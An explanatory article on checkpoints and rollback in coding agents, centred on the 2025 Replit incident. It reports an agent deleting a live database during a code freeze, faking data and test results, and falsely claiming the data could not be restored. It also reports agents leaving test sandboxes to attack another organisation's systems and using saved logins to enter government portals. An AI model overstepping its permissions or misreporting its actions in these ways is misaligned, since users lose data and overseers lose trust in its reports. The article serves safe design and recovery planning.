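# Workspace checkpoints in coding agents and the 2025 Replit production database deletion

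## The kinds of state a coding agent changes

A coding agent is a language model that does programming tasks by calling tools, such as a file editor and a command shell (a text interface for running other programs). The use of such agents spread quickly from 2025 on. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon et al., 2026) estimated that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub had adopted them by February 2026. Agents often run commands that no person has read first, so their mistakes can damage working files and live data. Many products therefore offer checkpoints, which are saved states that a user or an agent can return to. How much a checkpoint can undo depends on what the agent changed.

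A shop owner who keeps customers' details in a web application might ask an agent to add a field for phone numbers. The agent edits the source file that produces the customer form and installs a package (ready-made code by other programmers) that checks whether a number is valid. It starts a server to try out the form, adds a "phone" column to the customer table in the database, and sends a test email to see whether the confirmation message shows the new field. If the owner then changes her mind and wants everything back as it was, she can restore the old source file in a second, but she can't take back the email.

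### How an agent acts on a computer

A language model only produces text. A separate program, the harness, runs the model's tool calls and applies permissions to them. The harness starts a loop by sending the model the task and a list of available tools. The model replies with a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in the shell". If the reply is a tool call, the harness prompts the user for approval if its settings require that, runs the tool, and adds the result to the record of the exchange. It then sends the updated record to the model for the next round. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, describes one such harness and notes that a model could make hundreds of tool calls before handing control back to the user.

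Developers can configure how closely they supervise an agent's actions. Robbes and colleagues describe a range from approving every action by hand to setting the harness to accept any tool call.

Many harnesses run tools inside a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and services an agent's commands can reach. The sandbox may not cover every tool. In the harness that Bolin describes, it applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools that the user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. If the phone-number job needs the customer database, somebody has to give the agent a connection to it, and the sandbox then no longer protects the rows in that database.

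An agent's workspace consists of the files, installed packages, running processes and connected services it works with. The shop owner's job involved five kinds of state in and around that workspace.

### Five kinds of state, and what undoing each would mean

The conversation is the record of messages, tool calls and results. The harness sends this history to the model again each time it calls it, so cutting the last ten entries leaves the model with no record of them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) treats this part of an agent's state as always reversible, since it is only data that a program can shorten. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that in early text-only tasks, backtracking only required shortening the history. For the shop, this would be the least useful kind of undo, because the phone column would still be in the database and the model, with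 no record of having added it, might well try to add it again.

Undoing a change to the project files means putting the old text back and removing any new files. This can be exact if someone saved the old version before the agent overwrote it.

Installing the package put files on the disk, possibly outside the project, and may have replaced other packages with different versions. The test server is a running process that holds code and data in memory. Dong and colleagues stress that commands that delete files or install packages have lasting effects on the disk, whatever happens to the conversation. They also argue that disk and memory must be restored together. Restoring only the files leaves the server with contents in memory that no longer exist on the disk, and restoring only the process makes it resume among files that have changed since its state was saved.

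One more command can undo the database change by removing the phone column, but it also deletes every number that customers have entered since. A completed deletion is harder to undo, because the rows have to come from a copy or from retained history outside the live tables. Many database services offer point-in-time restore, which rebuilds a database as it stood at a chosen moment. But the agent is not the only one writing to a customer database, so restoring all of it to nine o'clock removes every order that came in after nine as well as the agent's mistake.

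Other companies run the external services that the shop uses, such as email delivery and payment processing. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups these services with databases as "remote" state, and notes that an agent can see and change such state only through the operations that the provider offers. Some of those operations can be reversed by another, as when an agent deletes a calendar entry it created. No operation reverses a sent email. Zhai and colleagues, who sort actions by how far anyone can reverse them, put sending an email among those for which one can only make amends afterwards, for example by sending a correction to a recipient who has already read the first message. This is a good reason to treat databases separately from the other services, since the owner of a well-run database can restore an earlier state from its history.

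### What a checkpoint brings back

The most familiar saved state in programming is the Git commit. Most software teams use the program Git to record versions of their files, and each recorded version is called a commit. A commit includes only the files that Git tracks, so it doesn't save a test server's memory or the rows of a customer table.

A snapshot is a point-in-time copy of a disk, a machine's memory or a database. Copy-on-write storage can keep snapshots small because the copies share whatever has not changed. A checkpoint is a saved state that a product lets its user restore, and the maker may build it from Git commits, snapshots or both. Restoring a checkpoint is called a rollback. A rollback may restore all of the workspace or only part of it, and the word "checkpoint" alone does not indicate which.

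Existing designs differ a good deal. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve agent systems and sorted their checkpoints by what a rollback restores:

- Framework checkpoints save the agent program's own records, such as the conversation, intermediate results and pending steps.
- Workspace checkpoints save mainly the project files. They are common in coding agents and generally leave out process memory, installed system software, active services and files outside the chosen folder.
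- Machine checkpoints save the file system and memory of the whole environment, including its running programs.

In a small formal model by Wu and colleagues, a checkpoint covers a set of components, *K*. A rollback returns each component in *K* to its saved state. A component outside *K* may keep its current state, restart from an earlier one or get its state from another source. The outside world, such as remote services, mailboxes and remote databases, stays as it is at the moment of the rollback. So even if a checkpoint covers every component of the agent system, rolling back to it does not undo an email that has already been sent.

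An external effect is a change in a system that the checkpoint does not cover. The phone column is therefore an external effect if the checkpoint holds only files, but a reversible change if the checkpoint also holds the database.

A rollback that covers only part of the workspace can produce a combination of states that never existed before. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that cleans up records in a remote database and writes a report on its changes to a local file. If the user rolls back the local files, the report disappears but the changed records remain. Similarly, if the harness rolls back the files but keeps the conversation, its descriptions of undone edits can mislead the model in its next steps. If the harness discards the conversation, the model loses the evidence of what has already failed.

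### Instructions, permissions and the code freeze

Software teams normally keep at least two databases. They use the development database while building the application, and it often contains invented records. The production database serves the live application and its users. A command that empties the customer table would be an annoyance to the shop owner in development, but in production it would delete her customer list. The command can be identical in both cases because the connection (typically an address and a password) determines which database receives it.

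Before a launch or over a holiday, a team may declare a code freeze, a period in which no changes are allowed. The owner can write "do not change anything until Monday" in the conversation, but this works only if the model follows the instruction. She can instead remove the agent's permission to write to the files and the database, which prevents changes whatever text the model produces, as long as the agent has no other route to the same data.

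Anthropic's documentation for its own coding agent makes this distinction. Instructions shape what the model tries to do, while the harness enforces the permission rules and decides which calls go ahead. Before executing the model's request, a harness may apply policy rules, validate the details of the request or wait for a human decision, according to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026). Users can also add their own checks through hooks, which *YUL* (2026) describes as small programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. When a hook blocks a tool call, the model receives the hook's message instead of a result and can try again with a corrected call.

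*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve frontier models 60 multi-step coding tasks and scored their compliance with 256 rules of the sort that teams write for their agents. The models complied in 72.1% to 85.9% of cases. They broke rules that, like a freeze, forbade something or set an upper limit 20.8% of the time. Compliance was lower, at 66.1% to 78.6%, for rules that went against what a model tends to do without them. This lower range is also relevant to a freeze, which matters most when the agent would otherwise have made a change.

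These percentages should be treated with some caution. Another language model helped reach 86.8% of the verdicts, and when Huang and colleagues replaced that judge with a different one on a small sample, the two agreed on only 62.1% of the cases. The rules also covered things like output format, workflow and code style, and a model may be more careful with an instruction to leave live data alone. Still, the results don't justify relying on a written instruction as the only protection for a production database. *ContextCov* (2026) names two circumstances in which agents violate clearly stated constraints: the instruction conflicts with what the agent finds in the project, or a long conversation dilutes it. Harnesses may also shorten long conversations. The one Bolin describes replaces the conversation with a condensed version once it passes a set length, so the model may then see an early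 instruction only in condensed form.

Enforced rules also have gaps. Anthropic warns that a rule that blocks a command by its wording does not block the same program invoked in another form, and it refers users who need a firm limit to sandboxing. Course slides from UT Austin describe two settings that a user should choose deliberately. The boundary determines what the agent can touch, and the operating system enforces it. The approval setting determines when the agent must stop for a human decision. A known weakness of approval is that people tire of the prompts when there are too many.

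Permissions can stop an agent from making a change, while checkpoints let someone reverse it afterwards. NIST, the US standards institute, advises in its contingency planning guide for federal information systems that prevention is preferable to recovery where feasible and cost-effective. Prevention is often only partly feasible for a coding agent, because an agent that is barred from altering any database cannot add the phone field. A sensible arrangement for the shop would let the agent alter the development database freely, with a way to reverse its changes, and keep the agent out of production until a person has reviewed the result.

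### The two measures of recovery

When prevention fails, the quality of a recovery depends on how much recent data was lost and how long the restoration took. Suppose the shop's last backup dates from 2 a.m., the agent deletes the customer table at 2 p.m., and the application works again at 5 p.m. The shop has lost twelve hours of data and three hours of service. Either loss can be small while the other is large, as when a backup made a minute before the deletion takes two days to load.

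NIST defines one planning target for data loss and another for downtime. The recovery point objective is the point in time before a disruption to which an organisation can recover its data, given its most recent backup copy, and it reflects how much loss the organisation can tolerate. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effect on other systems, and the work that depends on them, becomes unacceptable. Faster recovery generally costs more, so NIST recommends weighing that cost against the cost of the outage.

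Data loss can also lengthen the outage. NIST tells planners to allow time for reprocessing data after a system returns. If the shop has to collect twelve hours of orders from emails and payment records and type them back in, it can't resume normal work when the system returns at five.

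## The July 2025 Replit deletion and how the data came back

People build and publish applications on Replit's website by describing what they want to a coding agent. In July 2025, the agent emptied the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building there. Lemkin is a software investor who founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software founders. The agent wrote that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin tried Replit's rollback and it worked.

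Most of the public evidence consists of Lemkin's posts, his screenshots of the agent's messages and a few statements by Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. This evidence establishes the general course of events, but not which command deleted the data or how complete the recovery was.

### From the first post to the rollback

Lemkin described his first days on Replit in SaaStr's *Vibe Coding Is the Future. But Roll Your Own?*, a blog post that The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) dates to 12 July. Vibe coding means having a model write software from plain-language requests, with little or no reading of the code. He had built a prototype for fun in a few hours, then started on a product he hoped people would pay for. After two and a half days and $200 in fees, he thought it was 5% to 10% finished. He posted about the work on X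 from 13 July, which he counted as Day 4, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*.

The app was a front end for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. On Day 7, Lemkin reported $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan and said he was hooked. But on Day 8, 17 July, he complained that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, an automatic check on one small piece of code. He had the agent write an apology the same day, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, and found half-truths in that too.

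On 18 July, Day 9, Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted his production database during a code freeze. His posts, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025), describe the deletion as the end of the previous day's work, so it may have happened late on 17 July or overnight. *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025) reports that, by Lemkin's account, he discovered the deletion when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent for a reason. According to the transcription in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent at first wrote only that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since his last login. When Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the database, it answered yes. It said that data on 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies had been lost and that the change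 was irreversible.

Lemkin then posted that the rollback had worked. The Register dates this post to 19 July, but LatestLY's copy is dated 18 July. The Register also dates Lemkin's Day 7 post to 17 July, which was Day 8 by TechTarget's count. A time zone difference would explain both one-day discrepancies. On either date, he announced the recovery within about a day of his first public complaint.

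Lemkin went on using Replit, with less enthusiasm. On 20 July, according to The Register, he wrote that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. He added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this, in their first exchange of the day. He then found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database. Masad replied publicly on Sunday 20 July and said that he had contacted Lemkin on Friday morning, as soon as he saw the posts. By 22 July Lemkin had started using Replit again, reasoning that its competitors would not be much better and that he already knew this one.

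### The 4,000 invented people

Lemkin also reported that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Some retellings combine this with the deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident-monitor entry whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, describes the agent as fabricating data to cover up the deletion. The Register, which took the claim about the 4,000 records from a video Lemkin posted on LinkedIn, lists them among the agent's other errors, and CPO Magazine treats them as something the agent added to the project on its own. Neither suggests that the invented people replaced the 1,206 executives. Lemkin was already complaining about fake data on 17 July, before he knew of any deletion.

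The same confusion affects the often-repeated claim that Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register reports this remark in connection with the video, right after the passage on the fictional people. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, his company's own account, links the eleven warnings to the code freeze. He may have meant both.

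### What emptied the database

The best-documented part of the cause is that, until that summer, a Replit app had one database for both development and live customer data. Replit acknowledged this in the opening line of its announcement of the change, which the news aggregator PulseAugur carries. Thom writes in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that having one database made it simple to change the database's structure, though such changes could cause trouble for the deployed app. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *How Do Deployments Affect Production Postgres Data?*, the owner of a live app asked how to keep developing it without overwriting customers' data, and was told that two databases would be ideal but that Replit did not directly allow it.

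An agent doing ordinary development work on Lemkin's app was therefore working on the live data. Lemkin did not know this, and according to SaaStr's account, it never occurred to the team that the preview and the live app would share a database.

The freeze could not make up for this because it consisted only of text. In its messages, the agent quoted a directive that there be "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and another to show all proposed changes first. These read like standing instructions, which a Replit project can keep in a file called replit.md. Lemkin probably had them there as well as in the chat, although the press accounts do not name the file. According to SaaStr's account, it was impossible to enforce a true freeze on Replit at the time.

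The direct cause is less certain. In one of the screenshots, the agent confirms that it ran `npm run db:push` without asking. This command tells npm, a package manager for JavaScript projects, to run the project's script named "db:push". By convention, a script with that name pushes a schema, the description of a database's tables and their columns, to the database. On Replit the script probably called Drizzle, a toolkit that keeps the schema as a file in the project's code. Thom says Replit later chose Drizzle's command-line program to automate schema changes, and users in the forum thread *PostgreSQL Database Migrations* complain that the agent often ran db:push without checking the result.

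A push of this kind reads the schema file and the database's actual structure, works out which statements would make the database match the file, and runs them directly on the database without making a backup first. If the file has a phone column that the database lacks, the push adds the column and leaves the existing rows alone. If the database has a table that is no longer in the file, the push can drop the table and all its rows. The program may treat a renamed table as one table to drop and a new, empty one to create. Drizzle normally prompts for confirmation before running a statement that would lose data, but an option disables the prompt.

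A push does nothing if the schema file matches the database, but certain mismatches can cause it to empty the database. The agent later said the command had dropped the tables and replaced them with empty ones, which would be consistent with such a mismatch. Confirming this would require the schema file, the command's output or the database log, and neither Lemkin nor Replit seems to have published any of these.

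The order of events in the agent's account is also a problem. Its list of what went wrong begins with "I saw empty database queries", and the destructive command comes later. If the queries came back empty before the push, something else had already removed the rows, or the agent was querying the wrong tables. The model may also have made up this step as a motive for the push. The deletion is well established, but db:push is only the most likely mechanism.

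### How much weight each source can bear

Masad's post of 20 July is the strongest evidence that the deletion happened. He wrote that a Replit "agent in development deleted data from the production database" and that this should never be possible. Replit ran both the agent and the database, so he could check, and the admission was against his company's interest. The post gives few details, and it is weaker evidence for those because he wrote it within days of the deletion, before the internal review he promised.

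Lemkin's posts from those days are first-hand evidence of what he saw on his screen and when, but they are selective: The Stack points out that he did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Where the posts conflict with his later retelling, the posts are more reliable. In SaaStr's *The LIVE Complete Guide to Vibe Coding Without a Developer*, a write-up of a workshop he gave, he quotes the agent's "exact message", but the wording differs from that in the screenshots and begins with "JFC", an expletive he had used in his own posts. The retelling also describes the nine days in July as a month.

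Most press reports draw on the same posts and screenshots. They are useful mainly as transcriptions of that material and for the few statements reporters obtained directly.

The agent's "confession" is the least reliable evidence about the deletion, although it got the most attention. A harness may keep a log of tool calls, which lists the commands that ran. The agent's messages are not such a log, although Analytics India Magazine calls them "the AI's own logs". A language model generates its answers from the text in its context, including the question. If the earlier tool calls are still in the conversation, the model can repeat a command name correctly, so the mention of db:push has some value. The model has no comparable record of a motive, so "I panicked instead of thinking" isn't evidence of anything that happened inside it, but is what a person might write in an apology after an accident.

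Lemkin asked the agent leading questions. According to Tom's Hardware's transcription, he asked whether it had deleted the entire database "without permission during a code and action freeze". The agent's reply repeated that phrase almost word for word, adding "active". He also asked it to rate the severity of what it had done out of 100, and it answered 95.

Several of the agent's statements were false. It wrote that it had destroyed months of work, but the project was nine days old. It also wrote that the data was permanently lost and that it had destroyed all versions of the database, but the rollback then restored an earlier one. It described business operations as completely down, although The Stack thought "production" was a rather grand word for a quickly built test project.

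The record counts come from the same messages. SaaStr's account repeats them as its own figures, which supports them somewhat, because Lemkin knew roughly what he had put in the database. Nobody seems to have published a count taken from the database before or after the deletion.

### How the data came back

Recovering the data required an earlier state of the database that the deletion had not touched, a function to restore it, and a person willing to try the function after the agent had said recovery was impossible.

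Replit had offered rollback for some time. According to its quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, a rollback returns the app to an earlier checkpoint and discards everything after it, including "any database changes and AI conversation context". Replit (2025) announced previews of old checkpoints and a "time travel" feature in its changelog of 16 May, two months before the incident. Neon, which supplied Replit's databases, wrote that with this launch each entry in an app's history covered the state of the database as well as the code. Neon typically kept up to seven days of changes, and Replit could rewind the database to any moment in that period.

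Neon's history probably supplied this restore, though this is an inference. Fast Company reported that Lemkin used the database within Replit, and Changelog's *Neon is powering Replit's serverless Postgres* records that Replit's built-in PostgreSQL databases ran on Neon. Replit's *Database Upgrade* describes development databases staying on Neon until a later move to Replit's own system. A reply in the forum thread *LOL, "I have some concerning news about your existing data"... Database gone* refers to Neon-based point-in-time recovery as the backup that Replit keeps for its users. Masad wrote only that "we have backups" and that restoring a whole project took one click. He did not name Neon, and Replit may have had other copies.

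If it was Neon, the agent's claim to have destroyed all versions was close to impossible. A schema push acts on the live tables, while the history is kept in the storage system underneath. That system records a dropped table as one more change and keeps the older data for the length of the retention window, which is how far back the history reaches. To destroy the history, the agent would have needed administrative access to the storage, and nothing suggests that it had any.

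Lemkin's development database was also his live one, which exposed the contacts to the agent but probably also helped in recovering them. Replit's guide described a rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", so the checkpoint included the live data and rolling back restored it.

Accounts differ on who restored the data. Lemkin wrote that the rollback worked, and ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* repeats his account. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually", and Gil's *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* also says he retrieved it himself (the headline is wrong about the codebase, since the agent deleted the database). Fast Company says Replit recovered the data, while SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that the company confirmed a restore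 from backup. These accounts are compatible if Lemkin started the rollback and Replit's systems carried it out. Whether any of Replit's staff helped is unclear, though Masad had offered assistance that Friday.

Neither measure of recovery has a published value in this case. On data loss, SaaStr's account refers to an "eventual successful data recovery" but does not include the number of records recovered, which checkpoint Lemkin chose or how old it was. A list of business contacts changes slowly compared with a shop's orders, so restoring even an old checkpoint might have lost few rows. However, Lemkin had written that he and the agent rewrote the app's core pages the day before he reported the deletion, and made them much better. Rolling back to a checkpoint from before that work would have discarded the new code, and he did not mention whether the pages survived.

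The timing is known only roughly. The deletion came after Lemkin's last successful login and probably no earlier than the evening of 17 July. The post about the rollback appeared on 18 July or, at the latest, on the 19th. It is not known how much of that interval he spent believing the agent or how much the restore took.

The agent's false answer could have caused more than a few hours' delay, and according to SaaStr's account it nearly prevented the recovery. Because the history went back only about seven days, a user who believed the agent and spent two weeks rebuilding the contact list by hand might have found afterwards that the old data could no longer be restored. Replit attributed the answer to hallucination, according to SFist, and Masad added that the agent had lacked access to the proper internal documentation. The two explanations are compatible, since a model that has no description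 of the restore function will still answer questions about it.

### Reports of permanent loss

The data was recovered, but several accounts wrongly reported that the deletion was permanent or could not be rolled back. Analytics India Magazine wrote that there was no way to reverse the operation, and Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a deletion "without warning or rollback". Athrappully's article of 23 July says that Lemkin could not roll back, although it also quotes Masad on the backups. The OECD entry refers to permanent data loss.

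The error clearly came from Lemkin's first posts, which repeated the agent's statements, including "No ability to rollback". He corrected it within about a day, but the correction spread less widely. Lemkin himself has not always repeated it. In the workshop write-up, he summarized the incident as "Thousands of entries. Gone." and left out the restore. (The counts in the screenshots add up to about 2,400.) The write-up does advise readers to learn their platform's rollback system particularly well and to use it at least once a day during active development.

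### Platform failure or unread manual

Commentators disagreed about who was at fault. Some blamed Replit for letting a development agent reach live data. Others, most bluntly The Stack, said Lemkin should have read the manual and should not have trusted a language model's claims about what the platform could do.

The case against Replit rests mostly on its own statements. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible, and the company changed the database arrangement straight away. Replit also marketed itself to people who couldn't code. It advertised itself as "the safest place for vibe coding" and promoted the story of an operations manager with no coding skills who had saved his company $145,000. The platform chose which database the agent was connected to, and a user with no coding skills wouldn't know to ask about that choice, as a professional developer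 would.

The argument about the manual is weaker than it looks, even for the recovery. Replit's guide did say that rollback covered the database, so a user who had read it would have had good reason to doubt the agent. But the phrase "development environment" could easily lead someone who had just lost a *production* database to think that the promise didn't apply. Users also turned to the agent for help, and it contradicted Replit's own guide. Lemkin did eventually try the rollback, within about a day.

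The manual hardly helps with prevention, because knowing that a rollback exists does not stop an agent from dropping a table. Lemkin could have kept his own copy of the contacts, or held real records back until the app was finished, and an experienced engineer would probably have done both. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, similarly told TechTarget that organisations should apply the controls professional developers already use and not rely on AI guardrails alone. That is sound advice, but the most important of those controls, a separate development database, was not directly available on Replit.

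The platform therefore bears most of the responsibility for the deletion. Lemkin's habits and his early trust in the agent's answer explain some of the alarm and perhaps some of the delay.

### What Replit promised that month

Masad's post of 20 July and the company's announcements in the following weeks contained these commitments:

- **Separate databases.** Replit began over that weekend to roll out automatic separation of development and production databases. Replit launched it as a beta for new apps first, with other users to follow, and SaaStr understood that existing apps would move over automatically. Under the present arrangement the agent reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's *Development and production*.
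- **Staging environments.** Masad said that these were in the works. A staging environment is a private copy of the live system for final tests.
- **One-click restore.** PC Gamer presented this as newly in place and Fortune as an improvement to rollback. Masad's wording was that Replit already had backups and a one-click restore, which fits the May launch and the fact that Lemkin's rollback had worked two days earlier.
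- **Documentation for the agent.** Replit would force the agent to search the company's documentation. In its changelog of 1 August Replit (2025) announced that the agent now had the full documentation, along with a redesigned database pane that made it easier to tell development from production.
- **A planning or chat-only mode.** This was to let users discuss a project with the agent without risk to the code. Replit later released it as Plan Mode.
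- **A refund and a post-mortem.** Masad promised Lemkin his money back and a review of exactly what had happened.

Separate databases would have prevented this deletion, provided the agent had no other route to the live data. Better documentation would have made the false answer about rollback less likely, though a model can misread documentation or fail to consult it. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. A mode that withholds every tool for making changes does enforce one, but the freeze ends when the user leaves that mode to build something.

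Replit appears never to have published the post-mortem. The closest substitute is *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, a Replit blog post of about 600 words that mentions Lemkin's case as the kind of accident the company's new features should prevent. The post lists the checkpoint system among those features, although the system already existed when the deletion happened. A full post-mortem would have to give the command that ran, the time of the deletion, the checkpoint that Lemkin restored and the number of rows recovered.

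## Listing which real systems an agent can reach

Lemkin did not know that his agent's development work ran on the live database. A user can avoid this kind of surprise by listing, before the work starts, everything the agent could change or delete, both in the project folder and outside it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) uses the term "effective authority" for what an agent can cause with its tools, credentials and connections, except what an enforced control blocks.

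Salomon and colleagues describe three developers on one team who had switched off command approvals for their agents because the prompts slowed them down. The same development environments held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted production tables. The developers had just made these tables as temporary ones and meant to rebuild them, so the team lost nothing, but no control would have stopped the agents from deleting a customer table. Salomon and colleagues work for a security company and have not released the records behind this account. It is still a plausible example of how two settings that look tolerable separately can be dangerous together, and a good reason to keep approvals and credentials on the same list.

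### Reversible by whom

For each system listed, the user should ask whether anyone could reverse a destructive action there, and who could. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without waiting for another person. Finally, no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it.

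People easily overlook the requirement about authority. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) classes deleting a file from a remote store as irreversible if the program running the agent does not control the store. The store's administrator may still have a backup, so an entry such as "the hosting company's support staff, within seven days" is more useful than a yes or a no on whether the deletion can be reversed.

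### Six things to list, in order

The list starts with the agent's own machine and works outwards.

1. List the paths where the agent's commands can create, change or delete files. On a personal computer an agent usually runs with the user's own privileges, so without a sandbox this includes private documents, other programs' settings, synced cloud folders and any backup drive that happens to be plugged in. Giving the agent a directory of its own does not narrow the list. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent that started in a separate Git working copy used the Git database it shared with other copies to read another agent's unfinished solution. The owner can reverse a deletion if she has a commit or backup, provided the agent could not write to that as well.

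2. Find the credentials in files and environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. The shell commands that Anthropic's Claude Code runs inherit any secret in its environment, sandboxed or not, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A setting can withhold chosen secrets from sandboxed commands, but hooks and local tool servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. A container doesn't help if the secrets are inside it, as *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out. The owner can revoke a leaked key, though not retrieve what someone has already copied with it.

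3. Write down the scope of each credential: which service it opens, whether that service is the development or the production version, which operations it permits and when it expires. The name that someone once gave a key is a poor guide, and an agent deleted live data at the software company PocketOS with a token of overly broad scope. Many keys never expire by themselves. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other parties' tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, and 8.5% used OAuth, a standard with which a user can grant an application limited access. If one credential can delete both a database and its backups, there may be nobody who can reverse the deletion.

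4. List the network destinations that the agent's commands can contact, including internal services that ask for no password because they trust anything on the same network. Any destination that accepts data could also receive a secret, and nobody can reverse a disclosure.

5. List the websites where the agent's browser is already signed in. The power to reverse an action there lies partly with the user and partly with the company that runs the site.

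6. List the tools that manage cloud infrastructure, meaning rented servers, databases and storage. One command can remove all of these at once. Wang, Alam and colleagues, in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), record a case in which Claude Code ran the "destroy" command of Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources, and took down the production systems of DataTalks.Club. The user should check whether deleting a database also deletes its automatic backups, and whether the provider keeps deleted resources for a time.

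Each connected tool deserves its own entry because the effects of these tools differ widely. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools on 20 MCP servers into five classes by how far someone could undo a successful call. Most of the tools (333) only read data, but 115 of the other 203 fell into the least recoverable class. These labels are drafts. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, he agreed with the labels in only 75 of 148 ratings and chose a less recoverable class in 67. Some of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders would see the change, so users should expect to decide those points for their own cases.

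A list can also mark a system as unreachable when the agent can reach it. Salomon and colleagues recommend testing each configuration to confirm that a write to production fails or stops for approval. In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached other organisations' systems. In the most widely covered case, about 700 agents from OpenAI's security evaluations left supposedly isolated sandboxes and joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI could reset its sandboxes but could not roll back Hugging Face's systems.

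The finished list can also help the agent. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran five current models in them. In their version of the Replit case, the project's tests used the live database, and the models wiped its rows in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, every row survived. Across their experiments on warnings, adding a message after each tool output that named the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A message that stated only the fact left most of the harm in place. "Running the tests deletes the customer table" is therefore a better entry than "the tests use the production database", although taking away the production password is safer than either.

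### Accounts that are already signed in

A computer-use agent operates a browser or a whole desktop by receiving the contents of the screen and returning clicks and keystrokes. The browser's session includes cookies, small pieces of data that websites use to recognise a returning user. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) explains that the session authenticates the agent's requests as the user's at every site where the user is signed in.

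Such an agent doesn't need to be given a password, and a search for keys in files would not reveal this kind of access. If the shop owner asks an agent to test the phone-number form in her everyday browser, it can reach every account she has left open there, including her email, her payment provider's dashboard and her hosting company's control panel, even though the task involves only one website. *Agent Authenticator* adds that services cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's, so they cannot block one and allow the other.

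Agents do use this access. One of OpenAI's agents got into health websites run by the Australian government, among them a portal for Medicare statistics, and the government began investigating in September 2026. Wang and colleagues built an offline imitation of a portal with a sign-in saved in the browser. The five models used the sign-in to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and they entered it in none of 30 control sessions. This suggests that a saved sign-in is enough for agents to enter a restricted area when the task seems to lead there. Each model had only three attempts in a simulated portal, so the result does not show how often agents do this on real sites.

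Actions in an online account are also harder to undo than changes to local files. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a recovery system for agents that use graphical interfaces, lists deleting an account's archives and completing a financial settlement as irreversible. Restoring a checkpoint of the whole machine would bring back the signed-in browser but would not undo the agent's changes to the account. The simplest protection is a separate browser profile signed in only to the site under test, preferably with a test account.

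### 290 public reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what goes wrong at the file level. "YOLO mode" is a popular name for running an agent with all approvals switched off. The paper, presented at the operating systems conference SOSP, also introduces YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes for review.

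Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. GitHub issues accounted for 205 of them, social media for 31, product forums for 25, blog posts for 18 and the US National Vulnerability Database for 11. The reports concern 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports), Codex (61) and Cursor (37). The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action and, according to YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, kept only the earliest report of each event.

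The researchers then sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (demonstrated working attacks) and 83 weaknesses (flaws without demonstrated harm). They analysed 100 reports by hand to define the labels for impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290, producing a second set of labels for the first 100 and draft labels for the rest. The researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions.

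The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, and each figure excludes reports that lacked the relevant information. The denominators below come from an earlier preprint by Zhong and colleagues, and the percentages are the same in both versions.

| Question | Reports with a known answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | 207 | 44% wrote, 39% deleted, 17% leaked secrets |
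| Where was the harm? | 205 | 58% in the project, 42% outside it |
| How did the agent react? | 152 | 68% unaware, 21% apologised, 11% gave a false account |
| When did the user notice? | 201 | 83% at once, 10% later, 8% not at all |
| Could anyone recover the data? | 180 | 40% not fully, 29% with substantial effort, 31% easily |

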